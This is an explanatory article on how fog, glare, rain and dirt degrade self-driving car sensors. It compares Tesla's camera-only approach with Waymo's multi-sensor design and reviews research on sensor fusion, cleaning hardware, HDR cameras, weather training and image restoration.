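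With Tesla's FSD, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, and a cabin camera checks this. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends (2026), this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so glare that degrades the front camera can also disable the check on the driver who has to take over. Version 15 is meant to make monitoring available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but Tesla also made the monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles.

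An alert driver can still prevent a crash when the system gives no warning. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is accurate, the car did not detect that its sensing was degraded, and he had to notice the problem himself.

### Stopping, or staying off the road

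A driverless car needs a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach when it can't continue. This is often a controlled stop, preferably off the road. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second suddenly loses its camera view and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres and nearly seven seconds to stop. Until it stops, it can steer using its last good view, a map and its motion sensors, provided nothing moves into its path.

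On a foggy motorway, stopping in the lane could be worse than carrying on slowly. A driver coming up behind at 108 km/h with 100 metres of visibility would be in the same position as the car that hit the lorry at 88 km/h. Leaving at the next exit may be safer, but only if the system detects the fog while it can still see well enough to get there.

Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi typically has no steering wheel or pedals, so its passengers can't take over. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, which summarises a report by the news site Electrek. According to Tesla's guide for emergency crews, they can move a stopped Cybercab from its touchscreen after a camera on the side of the car verifies their identification. If the car stopped because its cameras were dirty, the side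 camera might be unable to verify it.

Operators can also keep their cars off the road. The robotaxi company Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 during a flash-flood warning. With service suspended, cars don't have to detect danger while moving, but all passengers lose the service, even where driving would have been safe. Suspensions also depend on forecasts, and a regional forecast can miss fog in a single valley. Cars already on the road could report poor visibility so that the operator can divert those behind them.

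The Cybercab guide lists "moderate" rain, fog and snow among the vehicle's operating conditions, on roads that include highways and city streets, UA.News reports. A robotaxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 90 metres from 108 km/h. Fog that limits detection to 50 metres would be manageable at the lower speed but could be fatal at the higher one, so an operator needs a minimum detection distance in metres for each speed.

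## Does adding more kinds of sensor solve the problem?

In fog, radar can detect a car that a camera misses, so adding radar seems likely to extend the distance at which a vehicle detects obstacles. The safety gain depends largely on how often both sensors fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a camera and a radar are each blind for 1% of driving time. The share of time when both are blind is

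*P*(both) = *P*(camera) × *P*(radar | camera),

where *P*(radar | camera) is the chance that the radar is blind when the camera is. If the failures are independent, that chance is still 1%, and both sensors are blind 0.01% of the time, or one hour in 10,000. If the radar fails in 30% of the camera's failures, both are blind 0.3% of the time, or 30 hours in 10,000. Each sensor is as reliable as before, but the pair fails 30 times as often.

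A third sensor may add little. If it fails in half of the cases where the other two fail, all three fail together 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the first two.

Adding a second sensor can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose each of two sensors independently misses 1% of obstacles and reports one false obstacle per 1,000 kilometres. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 0.01% of obstacles but brakes for about two false ones per 1,000 kilometres. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree has almost no false alarms but misses about 2% of obstacles.

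### How sensors fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly independent sensors. Weather is the most obvious cause. Thick fog blinds cameras and lidar together, the heaviest rain weakens lidar and radar by similar amounts, and slush from a passing lorry can cover all three.

Sensors of different kinds often share other parts of the car. A dip in the supply voltage can restart them all at once. A knock to a shared roof rack can turn them all by the same angle, so their readings of a pedestrian's position still match but are all wrong. If the sensors take the time from one clock and that clock jumps by a tenth of a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second misplaces everything on its map by 3 metres. Shared software can have the same effect, as it did on Qantas flight 72, where every flight computer had the same flawed filter.

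*Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of 66 studies, recommends duplicate power supplies and processors, and different algorithms for different sensors. It also describes cars that run separate processing chains and compare the results, such as one chain that uses a camera and lidar and another that uses radar and a camera. If both chains use the same camera, mud on its lens degrades both.

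### When two wrong sensors outvote a correct one

With three sensors, a system can take a majority vote. If each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which is about 0.03% when *p* is 1%. But suppose a lorry has stopped in fog, and only the radar detects it. The camera and lidar both report an empty road, and they win the vote by two to one.

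A better rule takes account of how much each reading means in the current conditions. By Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds that a lorry is there by

*P*(reading | lorry) / *P*(reading | empty road).

Suppose the odds that a lorry is ahead are 1 to 100 before any reading. The radar detects 90% of lorries and reports a ghost on 1% of empty roads, so a detection multiplies the odds by 90. In clear air, the camera and lidar each miss 1% of lorries and correctly report nothing on 99% of empty roads, so each "nothing" multiplies the odds by about 0.01. If the radar detects a lorry and the other two report nothing, the chance that the lorry is real is about 1 in 11,000. In fog, the camera and lidar each miss 90% of lorries, so each "nothing" multiplies the odds by only 0.91. The same three readings then give a 43% chance of a lorry, which is ample reason to brake.

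This works only if the system can reliably detect when fog is degrading its sensors. The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent of one another in any given weather.

### Where to combine the data

Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate, and it can happen at three stages. Early fusion joins the nearly raw data, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel. It keeps the most detail but requires precise alignment and timing. In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features, which are numbers that describe each part of the scene, and the system combines these, often on a shared overhead map. In late fusion, each sensor's network produces its own list of objects, and the system merges the lists.

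According to *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, feature-level fusion most often scores highest on benchmarks, while late fusion works best with degraded sensors because a fault affects only one sensor's list of detections. But late fusion can discard weak evidence. If the camera and the lidar each detect a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3 and each list requires 0.5, the pedestrian appears in neither. The review's ranking is a qualitative judgement, because the studies differed too much to pool their results.

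In feature-level fusion, a sensor that sends corrupted data can do more harm than one that sends nothing. Developers can train the system to handle missing data, but corrupted data arrive in the expected format, so the network mixes them into the shared map with the good data.

Thai and colleagues measured an extreme example with MoME, a detector that has separate sub-models for the camera, the lidar and the two together. Its mean average precision (mAP), out of 100, was 71.2 on clean data. It fell to 42.4 with no lidar data and to 10.8, about a quarter of that, with crosstalk (stray pulses from other lidars). This weakness seems particular to MoME, since three other detectors in the same comparison scored 67 to 69 with crosstalk, averaged over a range of strengths.

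A milder version of the problem is more common. In the second-heaviest simulated snow that Zhang and colleagues tested, a lidar-only detector scored 11.9 and a camera-only detector scored 0.0. All seven detectors that combined the two sensors scored between 6.4 and 7.6. The camera input probably lowered their scores, although differences in design may also have contributed.

### Training with sensors removed

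Developers can prepare a network for a lost sensor by randomly removing one during training, a method called modality dropout. Zhang and colleagues trained their detectors with data from both sensors in half of the samples, only the cameras in a quarter and only the lidar in a quarter. When they used this method alone on BEVFusion-MIT, the detector's score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its score on clean data dropped by almost 11 points.

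Their own system, Grace-BEV, adds a choice between two sub-models that place the camera images on the overhead map. Sub-model A uses lidar distances to do so, and sub-model B uses only the images. A small network called a router examines the lidar features and calculates a weight *α* between 0 and 1:

***F*** = *α****F***ᴀ + (1 − *α*)***F***ʙ.

A second component then strengthens or weakens individual features in each cell of the map, including those from the lidar. The team trained the camera-only path first, then the router and the second component, and finally everything together. Training everything together from the start gave a score of only 4.8 without lidar.

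| Condition | BEVFusion-MIT | With modality dropout only | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| No lidar data | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| No camera data | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Four lidar beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |

Grace-BEV also raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to over 34 in two other detectors. It added less than a tenth of a millisecond to BEVFusion-MIT's processing time.

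Without lidar, Grace-BEV scored 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only path scored on its own (32.6). Grace-BEV therefore prevents a failed lidar from degrading the camera's detections, but the car is left with a camera-only system that scores less than half as well as the full one. Most of this benefit comes from having a camera-only path at all. When the team forced the system to use only sub-model B, it still scored 31.6. In the heaviest simulated snow, which blinded both sensors, Grace-BEV raised the score from 0.5 to only 2.5.

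### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues aimed at sensors that are corrupted but still present. They left a finished detector unchanged and added small modules that correct its features just before fusion. In simplified form, each module replaces a feature *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *γR*(*x*),

where *R*(*x*) is the learned correction and *γ* controls its size. Because *γ* starts at zero, the detector initially behaves exactly as before, and training changes only the modules. This could suit a carmaker that has already validated a detector and doesn't want to retrain it, though it would still have to test the modified system.

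On KITTI-C, the modules raised the average score of the Focals Conv-F detector on damaged data from 73.65 to 77.01, and its score on clean data barely changed. Most of the gain came from simulated weather, where the score rose by about 20 points in snow and rain and by 15 in fog. The modules increased processing time from 43.5 to 47 milliseconds.

The gain was much smaller with MoME. Averaged over six sensor failures, the detector kept 81.4% of its clean score with the modules, up from 80.1% without them, but almost half of that increase came from a drop in the clean score. As expected, the modules didn't help when lidar data were missing, since they can only correct data that exist. With crosstalk, they raised the score from 10.8 to 16.3, still far below the 42 that MoME achieves without lidar. Detecting the crosstalk and switching off the lidar would work much better than trying to repair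 the data.

### Weighting each region by its reliability

Switching off a whole sensor wastes data when mud covers only a tenth of the lens. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), Tao, Jin and colleagues trained a driving system to estimate the reliability of each region of its camera image and lidar map.

Their software damages clean training data in 13 ways and records a mask *M*, which is 0 where the data are intact and 1 where they are destroyed. The network learns to report an uncertainty *V* that rises with the damage:

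log *V* = log *V*clean + 3*M*.

A destroyed region should therefore have about 20 (e³) times its normal uncertainty, though one of the network's outputs uses a larger factor. The system then multiplies each region's features by exp(−*ηV*), where *η* is a learned constant. If *η* is 0.2, the features of a clean region with *V* = 1 keep 82% of their strength, and those of a muddy region with *V* = 12 keep 9%. A separate weight adjusts how much the system relies on the camera as a whole relative to the lidar.

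Tao and colleagues tested the system on 36 simulated routes, each with a persistent fault. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. The main comparison was with TransFuser, an established system that combines features according to their content and doesn't estimate their reliability.

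| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Giving both sensors equal weight was the worst approach. With the camera damaged, a system that used only that camera scored 18.4, slightly more than the equal-weight system, which also had an intact lidar. The difference is within the variation between runs.

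The gains over TransFuser are substantial, but they were measured on the same 13 types of fault that the network had trained on. One of those types, a colour shift, hardly changed the estimated uncertainty. The comparison includes no runs with undamaged sensors, so it doesn't show how much of its normal ability the system kept. All three studies used simulated damage, and none tested radar; they combined only cameras and lidar, which fog degrades at the same time.

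### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Elon Musk and others have made several arguments for using cameras alone.

One is that sensors conflict. Electrek (2025) quotes Musk as writing that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", and in a post reproduced by Stocktwits he asks which sensor wins when they disagree. The problem is real, as the snow and crosstalk results show. But the answer can depend on the weather, as in the example of the lorry, and removing the radar only hides the disagreement. If the camera misses the lorry, a camera-only car has no second reading to warn it. In all 25 of the simulated weather settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, every combined detector outscored the camera-only one.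 (The camera-only detector is an older design, which exaggerates the gap.)

Adding more kinds of sensor doesn't guarantee a better system. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time braking tests, the Subaru, which had two cameras and no radar, did far better than the two cars that had a camera and radar.

Cost is a stronger argument against extra sensors in private cars than in robotaxis. *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that Electrek has heard a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost about $60,000, roughly $20,000 more than Tesla's. Spread over 300,000 miles of taxi service, $20,000 comes to about 7 cents per mile, whereas a private buyer has to pay it up front. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that each generation of the company's hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last.

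Cheaper cars can also spread faster and collect more training data, though more data can't restore what fog has removed from a picture. Contrary Research adds that Tesla does without the detailed maps that Waymo can spend months making for each new city. But a company can choose its maps and its sensors separately, and lidar hasn't kept Waymo small. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by July 2026 and has around 4,000 vehicles, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi’s biggest weather problem* (2026) reports that Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base and opened driverless service in its eighth city in November.

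Finally, people drive by sight, which proves that vision can be enough for human-level driving. Dolgov accepts this and considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance. But it is weaker evidence that vision is enough to drive more safely than people do, particularly in fog and darkness, where people also see badly. The argument also depends on having software that interprets a scene as well as a human brain does.

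### The case for several kinds of sensor

The main argument for adding more kinds of sensor is that they rely on different physics, so conditions that defeat one may not defeat another. Waymo's Dolgov showed recordings from a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost empty while lidar showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a tree branch got stuck on a Waymo car, which used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. These examples show that a second kind of sensor can help when the first fails, but they don't show how often that happens, because a company picks its best examples. In thick fog, only radar still works, and its picture is coarse.

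Another argument is that lidar and radar measure distance directly, while a camera has to infer it. When a car 1.8 metres wide is 100 metres away, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that measures it one pixel too narrow places it almost 6 metres too far away. A lidar that mistimes the echo by a nanosecond is wrong by 15 centimetres at any distance. Camera systems reduce their errors by using many frames and other clues, such as where the tyres meet the road, but these clues also become less reliable in poor visibility. Sterling Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now at General Motors, adds that radar measures relative speed directly, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Like Dolgov, Anderson has an interest in the outcome, because General Motors plans to sell cars with all three kinds of sensor.

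Musk has provided some evidence for their side. In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that when asked why not later, Musk said the company was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lidar can detect a kitten without street lighting, but it can't ensure that the car avoids one, and a Waymo has run over a cat.

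Dolgov claims that "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for driverless cars. This is plausible, given how much information cameras lose in fog and darkness, but Electrek reports no measurements to support it. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told a podcast that a camera-only system would struggle to reach superhuman safety in the near term but could do so eventually, Stocktwits reports. Uber works with several of Tesla's rivals.

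### Why crash rates don't settle the dispute

Waymo claims in its safety report that its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would have had. Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Waymo's figure is good evidence that a car with several kinds of sensor can be much safer than a human driver. Neither company's figure shows how much the choice of sensors contributed to the result.

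Tesla has still driven too few miles for a precise comparison. ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* cites a study that found 0.47 injury crashes per million miles for robotaxis in Phoenix, where Waymo is the only operator. A fleet with that rate would have about a 23% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury crash. Tesla's rate could therefore be lower than Waymo's, equal to it or somewhat higher.

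The fleets also drive in different conditions. Tesla's robotaxis stay off highways, and the median speed just before impact in their 43 reported crashes was 1 mph. Tesla's injury-free total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. In San Francisco, Zoox takes most riders only to about a dozen preselected destinations. Location alone can change the crash rate considerably. In the study cited by ABC15, robotaxis had 3.43 crashes of any kind per million miles in Phoenix but more than 5 in each of four other cities, although Waymo operates in all five.

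A fleet's crash rate can also change with the mix of roads it drives on, even when its sensors stay the same. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article, notes that the share of Tesla's driver-assistance miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Many robotaxi crashes have little to do with sensing. Of the 186 crashes that Waymo reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times. The companies also differ in their software, maps and remote assistance. A Waymo executive told Fortune (2025) that the lack of comparable safety metrics rules out a statistical comparison with other systems.

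A company could isolate the effect of the sensors by training two systems with equal effort on recordings from one fleet, giving one system the data from all the sensors and the other only the camera data. It could then count how many obstacles each system detects in time to stop, with separate counts for clear days, darkness, fog and rain. No robotaxi company appears to have published such a test.

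## Can cleaning, better cameras, training or image restoration recover what is lost?

A carmaker can clean its sensors or buy better ones to save information that dirt or glare would otherwise destroy. Training and image restoration can only make better use of what the sensors recorded, because processing data cannot increase the information it carries about the scene (the data-processing inequality).

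### Hoods, coatings and heaters

A lens hood reduces stray light inside the lens by blocking sunlight from outside the picture. It can't help when the sun is in the picture.

Coatings change the shape of the water drops that stick to a window, and the hydrophobic (water-repellent) type, used in many products sold for keeping sensors clear, may be the wrong choice. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, put single drops on four lidar covers with different coatings, and a hydrophobic cover did worst. Its drops were almost hemispheres, which act as strong lenses and bend the laser away from its target. In a simulation, a 1-millimetre drop cut the light reaching the detector from 91% of the laser's power to 10%.

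A superhydrophobic cover did best, because it repels water so strongly that raindrops tend to bounce off. A hydrophilic cover, on which drops spread flat, came second. But the team had earlier found that hydrophilic covers preserve the lidar's view only in lighter rain, and drops also slide off them slowly. Water-repellent sprays wear off and must be reapplied often.

Heating a window above the dew point prevents condensation, and more heat melts ice. A layer of ice 1 millimetre thick on a window 5 centimetres square weighs about 2.3 grams. Warming it from −10 °C and melting it takes about 800 joules, so a 10-watt heater needs at least 80 seconds, and longer in a cold wind. Switching the heater on before ice forms can avoid this delay. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating elements that lets the company's cars keep driving in winter,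 but gives no measurements.

### Air jets and washers

Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, built an air jet for camera lenses from standard parts costing less than €100. A blower pushes air through tubes to a flat nozzle beside the lens. A small object detector found a pedestrian in 100% of frames when it wasn't raining, 8.3% in rain without the air jet and 41.6% in rain with it. The test used one camera, 100 seconds of video per condition and a detector from 2020, so the figures may not apply to newer systems.

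Washers work well on fresh, thin dirt. In *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) sprayed lidar windows with water mixed with dust, clay or cement, then washed them with low-pressure water for one second and air for another. When the mixture was still wet and contained 10% or 30% solids, one wash cleaned at least 94.5% of the window. When it contained 50% kaolin, a fine clay, one wash removed almost nothing.

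Drying made the dirt harder to remove. After artificial bird droppings had dried under a heater for five minutes, the share that one wash removed was 62 percentage points lower. A second wash helped considerably with several of the thicker mixtures. Son and colleagues measured the clean area in photographs, so their results don't show how much lidar range the washing restored.

Thick mud can blind a lidar almost completely. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, a day of driving through muddy puddles in Nevada left a front lidar with almost no visibility. When the researchers reproduced that mud on a test lidar, the lidar recorded up to 99.9% fewer points on a target.

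Cleaning can cause problems of its own. In preliminary simulations for *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms*, Mane and Makam (2026) found that mud washed off one part of a vehicle can land on the windscreen within a certain range of speeds. The spray may also block the sensor's view. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second wash like the one Son's team used, so it should avoid washing sensors with overlapping views at the same time.

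### Cameras with a wider dynamic range

The sun's disc can be more than a million times as bright as a shaded road, a ratio of over 120 decibels. The ordinary pixel described earlier, which holds 10,000 electrons, covers a range of only 74 decibels. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras reduce the gap in several ways, each with a drawback.

One method combines a long exposure with a short one. If the short exposure lasts a sixteenth as long, it can record light 16 times as bright before its pixels fill up. That adds 24 decibels of dynamic range, for a total of 98. However, the combined image has extra noise where the software switches from one exposure to the other. A pixel that just fills up in the long exposure has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. In the short exposure, the same pixel collects only 625 electrons, and the ratio is 25. Moving objects can also blur, because the two exposures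 happen at different times. If they are 10 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between them and may appear with a double edge.

Another method divides each pixel into a large light-sensitive area and a small one, and exposes both at once. This avoids most double edges, but the small area takes space from the large one. If it occupies a fifth of the pixel, the large area collects 20% less light at night, which lowers its signal-to-noise ratio by at least 11%.

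The small area can also reduce LED flicker, because even in bright sunlight it fills slowly enough to allow the 10-millisecond exposure needed for the pulsing traffic light in the earlier example. But a car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time, which blurs it in the image.

Waymo (2026) says its new 17-megapixel camera can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights or emergency lights shine straight at it. The company gives no figure for the camera's dynamic range, and it relies on lidar and radar when the camera's view is limited.

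### Raw data and Tesla's "photon counting"

Image signal processors normally produce pictures for people, and they can discard detail that an object detector could use. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), they convert finely graded raw data into 8-bit images, which have only 256 levels of brightness. Suppose a 12-bit sensor, whose maximum value is 4,095, records a pedestrian's coat as 2,000 and the sunlit wall behind it as 3,000. If the processor brightens the picture fourfold to show detail in the shadows, both come out as 255, and the coat can't be told apart from the wall. A detector that used the raw data could still separate the two. But if the light had saturated both pixels, both raw values would be 4,095, and no processing could recover the difference from them.

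Raw data can also help in the dark. *Dark-ISP* (2025) argues that ordinary processing loses information and adds noise, which makes objects harder to detect in low light. Raw values are proportional to the light that reached the sensor, but *ILLRAW* (2026) notes that in low light they often fall within a narrow range, which makes them harder for a detector to use. A compromise is to keep the image processor but tune it for the detector instead of for human viewers. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) reports that this beat both the default processing and other learned methods, including in low light.

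Tesla's "direct photon count" appears to be a version of the same idea. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked how Tesla's cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk replied that glare does not blind them, because Tesla bypasses the image signal processor, which he said washes out the picture and adds noise. He claimed that the car can drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and sees in fog slightly better than the average person.

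Musk's explanation is plausible for glare that the processor makes worse, but it can't be true of pixels that sunlight has saturated. Bypassing the processor also doesn't remove stray light inside the lens or restore contrast that fog removed before the light reached the camera. The name is confusing because an ordinary image sensor adds up charge during an exposure rather than counting individual photons.

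No test results for Tesla's photon counting technique appear to be public. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, results of tests in poor visibility and a list of the hardware and software versions that use it. For each of the nine crashes under investigation, the agency asked whether the car had photon counting and whether the technique would have improved detection. It also asked whether Tesla had changed the thresholds for its poor-visibility warnings because of photon counting. A company that overestimates its cameras might set the warnings to come too late.

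### Training on bad weather

Developers can add fog, rain or noise to clear pictures and train the model on the results. These pictures don't need new labels, because a pedestrian stays in the same place when software adds fog. Real bad-weather pictures are more realistic but harder to label, because the weather can hide objects from the people labelling them, who may need lidar data or a clear picture of the same scene.

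Training on simulated fog can also teach a model to guess. If the fog completely hides a pedestrian but the label remains, training penalises the model for missing someone who isn't visible. The model may then learn to rely on the surroundings, for example by reporting pedestrians wherever there is a crossing. Developers can avoid this by removing labels for objects the fog has hidden.

Gains can be large in conditions that resemble the training data, as Panwar and colleagues showed with their fog-trained detector. There is much less evidence about unfamiliar conditions. A strict test would leave one condition out of training, for example by training on fog and rain and testing on snow.

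Training for bad conditions can reduce accuracy in good ones. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used only random sensor removal during training, but their complete system avoided the loss. Developers should therefore report accuracy in both good and bad conditions.

### Adapting on the road

A model can also adjust itself while it is in use. Many networks rescale each internal feature *x* to

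(*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the feature's average and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather. A strong edge with a value of 18 then becomes (18 − 10)/4 = 2. If fog reduces the average to 6 and the standard deviation to 1, the same edge has a value of 8. With the old settings it becomes −0.5, which looks like no edge at all. If the system recalculates *μ* and *σ* from recent frames, the edge becomes (8 − 6)/1 = 2 again.

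This adjustment needs no labels, but without them nothing checks whether it was right. If a car waits behind a white lorry for a minute, the recent frames show mostly lorry, and the new settings may suit nothing else. The adjustment also amplifies noise as well as edges. The model that drives the car is then no longer exactly the one the carmaker tested. Switching between a few tested settings for clear weather, fog and darkness would be less flexible but easier to validate.

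### Why a restored picture can contain invented detail

Restoration software tries to turn a degraded picture into a clear one before the detector sees it. For fog, the simplest method reverses the formula given earlier:

*J* = (*I* − *A*(1 − *t*)) / *t*.

In the earlier example, fog with a brightness *A* of 200 let through 22% of the light from a coat and a wall, and the camera recorded them as 164 and 178. With the correct *t*, the formula recovers their true brightnesses, 40 and 100, apart from rounding and amplified noise. But *t* depends on distance, which a single picture doesn't measure. If the software uses 15% for *t*, it calculates about −38 for the coat, which it has to record as black, and about 51 for the wall.

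Newer restorers are neural networks that learn from pairs of degraded and clear pictures. Where the degraded picture contains too little information, the network relies on what such scenes usually look like. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to blend the possible scenes into a blur, while a generative network produces one sharp, plausible scene. In the earlier example of a patch erased by glare, where a pedestrian stands in one frame in 1,000, even a perfect generative network would draw a pedestrian about once in 1,000 tries, whether or not anyone was present.

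The sharpness of a restored image can raise the detector's confidence scores and hide the damage from software that checks image quality, so that software should check the original image.

### SenseWeather: does restoration help the detector?

Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SenseWeather* whether restored images help other models perform their tasks. They simulated five industrial and coastal sites and captured each view in clear conditions and again in rain, snow, dust, fog or darkness. Each view also had a depth image, which records distances, and an infrared image. The restoration models trained on about 10,000 image pairs from one dock. The main test had 625 views, most from the other four sites, with the weather at 80% to 100% of its maximum strength.

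Four restorers used only the camera picture. Two of them, Qwen-Image-Edit and RealFill, then ran again with the depth and infrared images added. The detectors never changed, so any difference in a detector's scores came from the picture. The table shows average precision out of 100 for four of the five detectors.

| Picture given to the detector | Grounding DINO | Florence-2 | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World |
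|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded, not restored | 30.9 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| MAE, camera only | 11.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Pix2Pix-Turbo, camera only | 28.4 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| RealFill, camera only | 26.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| RealFill with depth and infrared | 30.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, camera only | 35.7 | 18.3 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen with depth and infrared | 41.1 | 20.8 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
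| Clear original | 42.1 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 7.5 |

Three of the four camera-only restorers made all four detectors less accurate than they were on the untouched bad picture. Qwen was the exception. For Grounding DINO, it recovered 43% of the accuracy lost to bad conditions, and 91% with the extra sensors. (The fifth detector, Falcon, scored only 4.0 even on clear pictures, so its results say little.)

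Adding depth and infrared images improved both restorers for every detector, by 0.5 to 5.4 points over the same restorer without them. The extra sensors supply new information, so this is consistent with the data-processing inequality. But even with both extra sensors, three of the four detectors in the table did worse on RealFill's pictures than on the untouched ones.

Ke and colleagues also asked two sizes of a vision-language model 939 questions about the pictures. With the Qwen restorer and both extra sensors, the larger model's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.8% at counting objects and from 65.8% to 76.4% at identifying them. It didn't improve at judging whether an object was present, which is the most relevant of the three tasks for a car that has to detect a pedestrian. Its accuracy on that task was 74.2% with the degraded pictures and 74.1% with the restored ones.

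Compared with camera-only restoration, the extra sensors added an average of 7.1 points in fog, 6.4 in dust and 4.3 in darkness, but only 0.9 in rain and nothing in snow. The team attributes the weak results in rain and snow to the simulator, which altered the pictures less in those conditions. The gain in fog may be smaller on a real vehicle, because real fog also weakens lidar and infrared signals.

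### Why image quality and weather strength can mislead

Developers often judge a restored picture by how closely its pixels match a clear original. In *SenseWeather*, this was a poor guide to whether the restoration helped detectors. Adding depth and infrared to the Qwen restorer raised every detector's score, yet the average pixel error grew from 42.9 to 50.6 on a scale of 255. With RealFill, both measures improved. The pixel errors and detection scores come from different sets of pictures, so the comparison isn't exact.

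The two measures can diverge. For example, a distant pedestrian who covers 250 pixels takes up about 0.1% of a 512-by-512 picture. If a restorer erases the pedestrian and leaves each of those pixels off by 60 levels, the average error rises by only 0.06. Making the whole picture 5 levels too bright can raise the average error by 5 without hiding anyone.

The strength of the simulated weather was a poor guide to detection accuracy too. In a separate test, Ke's team increased rain, snow, dust and fog in ten steps while keeping the scene fixed. The pixel error rose almost steadily, but the detectors' accuracy depended only weakly on the setting and often didn't fall consistently from one step to the next. Each step had only ten views, so a few objects could change how the steps ranked. Panwar and colleagues, who measured fog in metres of visibility, found a steady decline in accuracy. Ke's result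 is a good reason not to treat a simulator's weather setting as a measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that thicker fog is harmless.

A useful test of restoration runs the same detector on the restored and untouched pictures, as Ke's team did. It should also include a detector trained on degraded pictures, because retraining may work better than restoration and doesn't add invented detail to the picture. The test should count misses and false detections separately, since restoration can both remove real pedestrians from a picture and add false ones.

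Developers can test whether image restoration invents detail by using pairs of foggy scenes that are identical except that one contains a pedestrian. If the restored pictures show a pedestrian equally often in both scenes, they give no information about whether one was there, however realistic they look.
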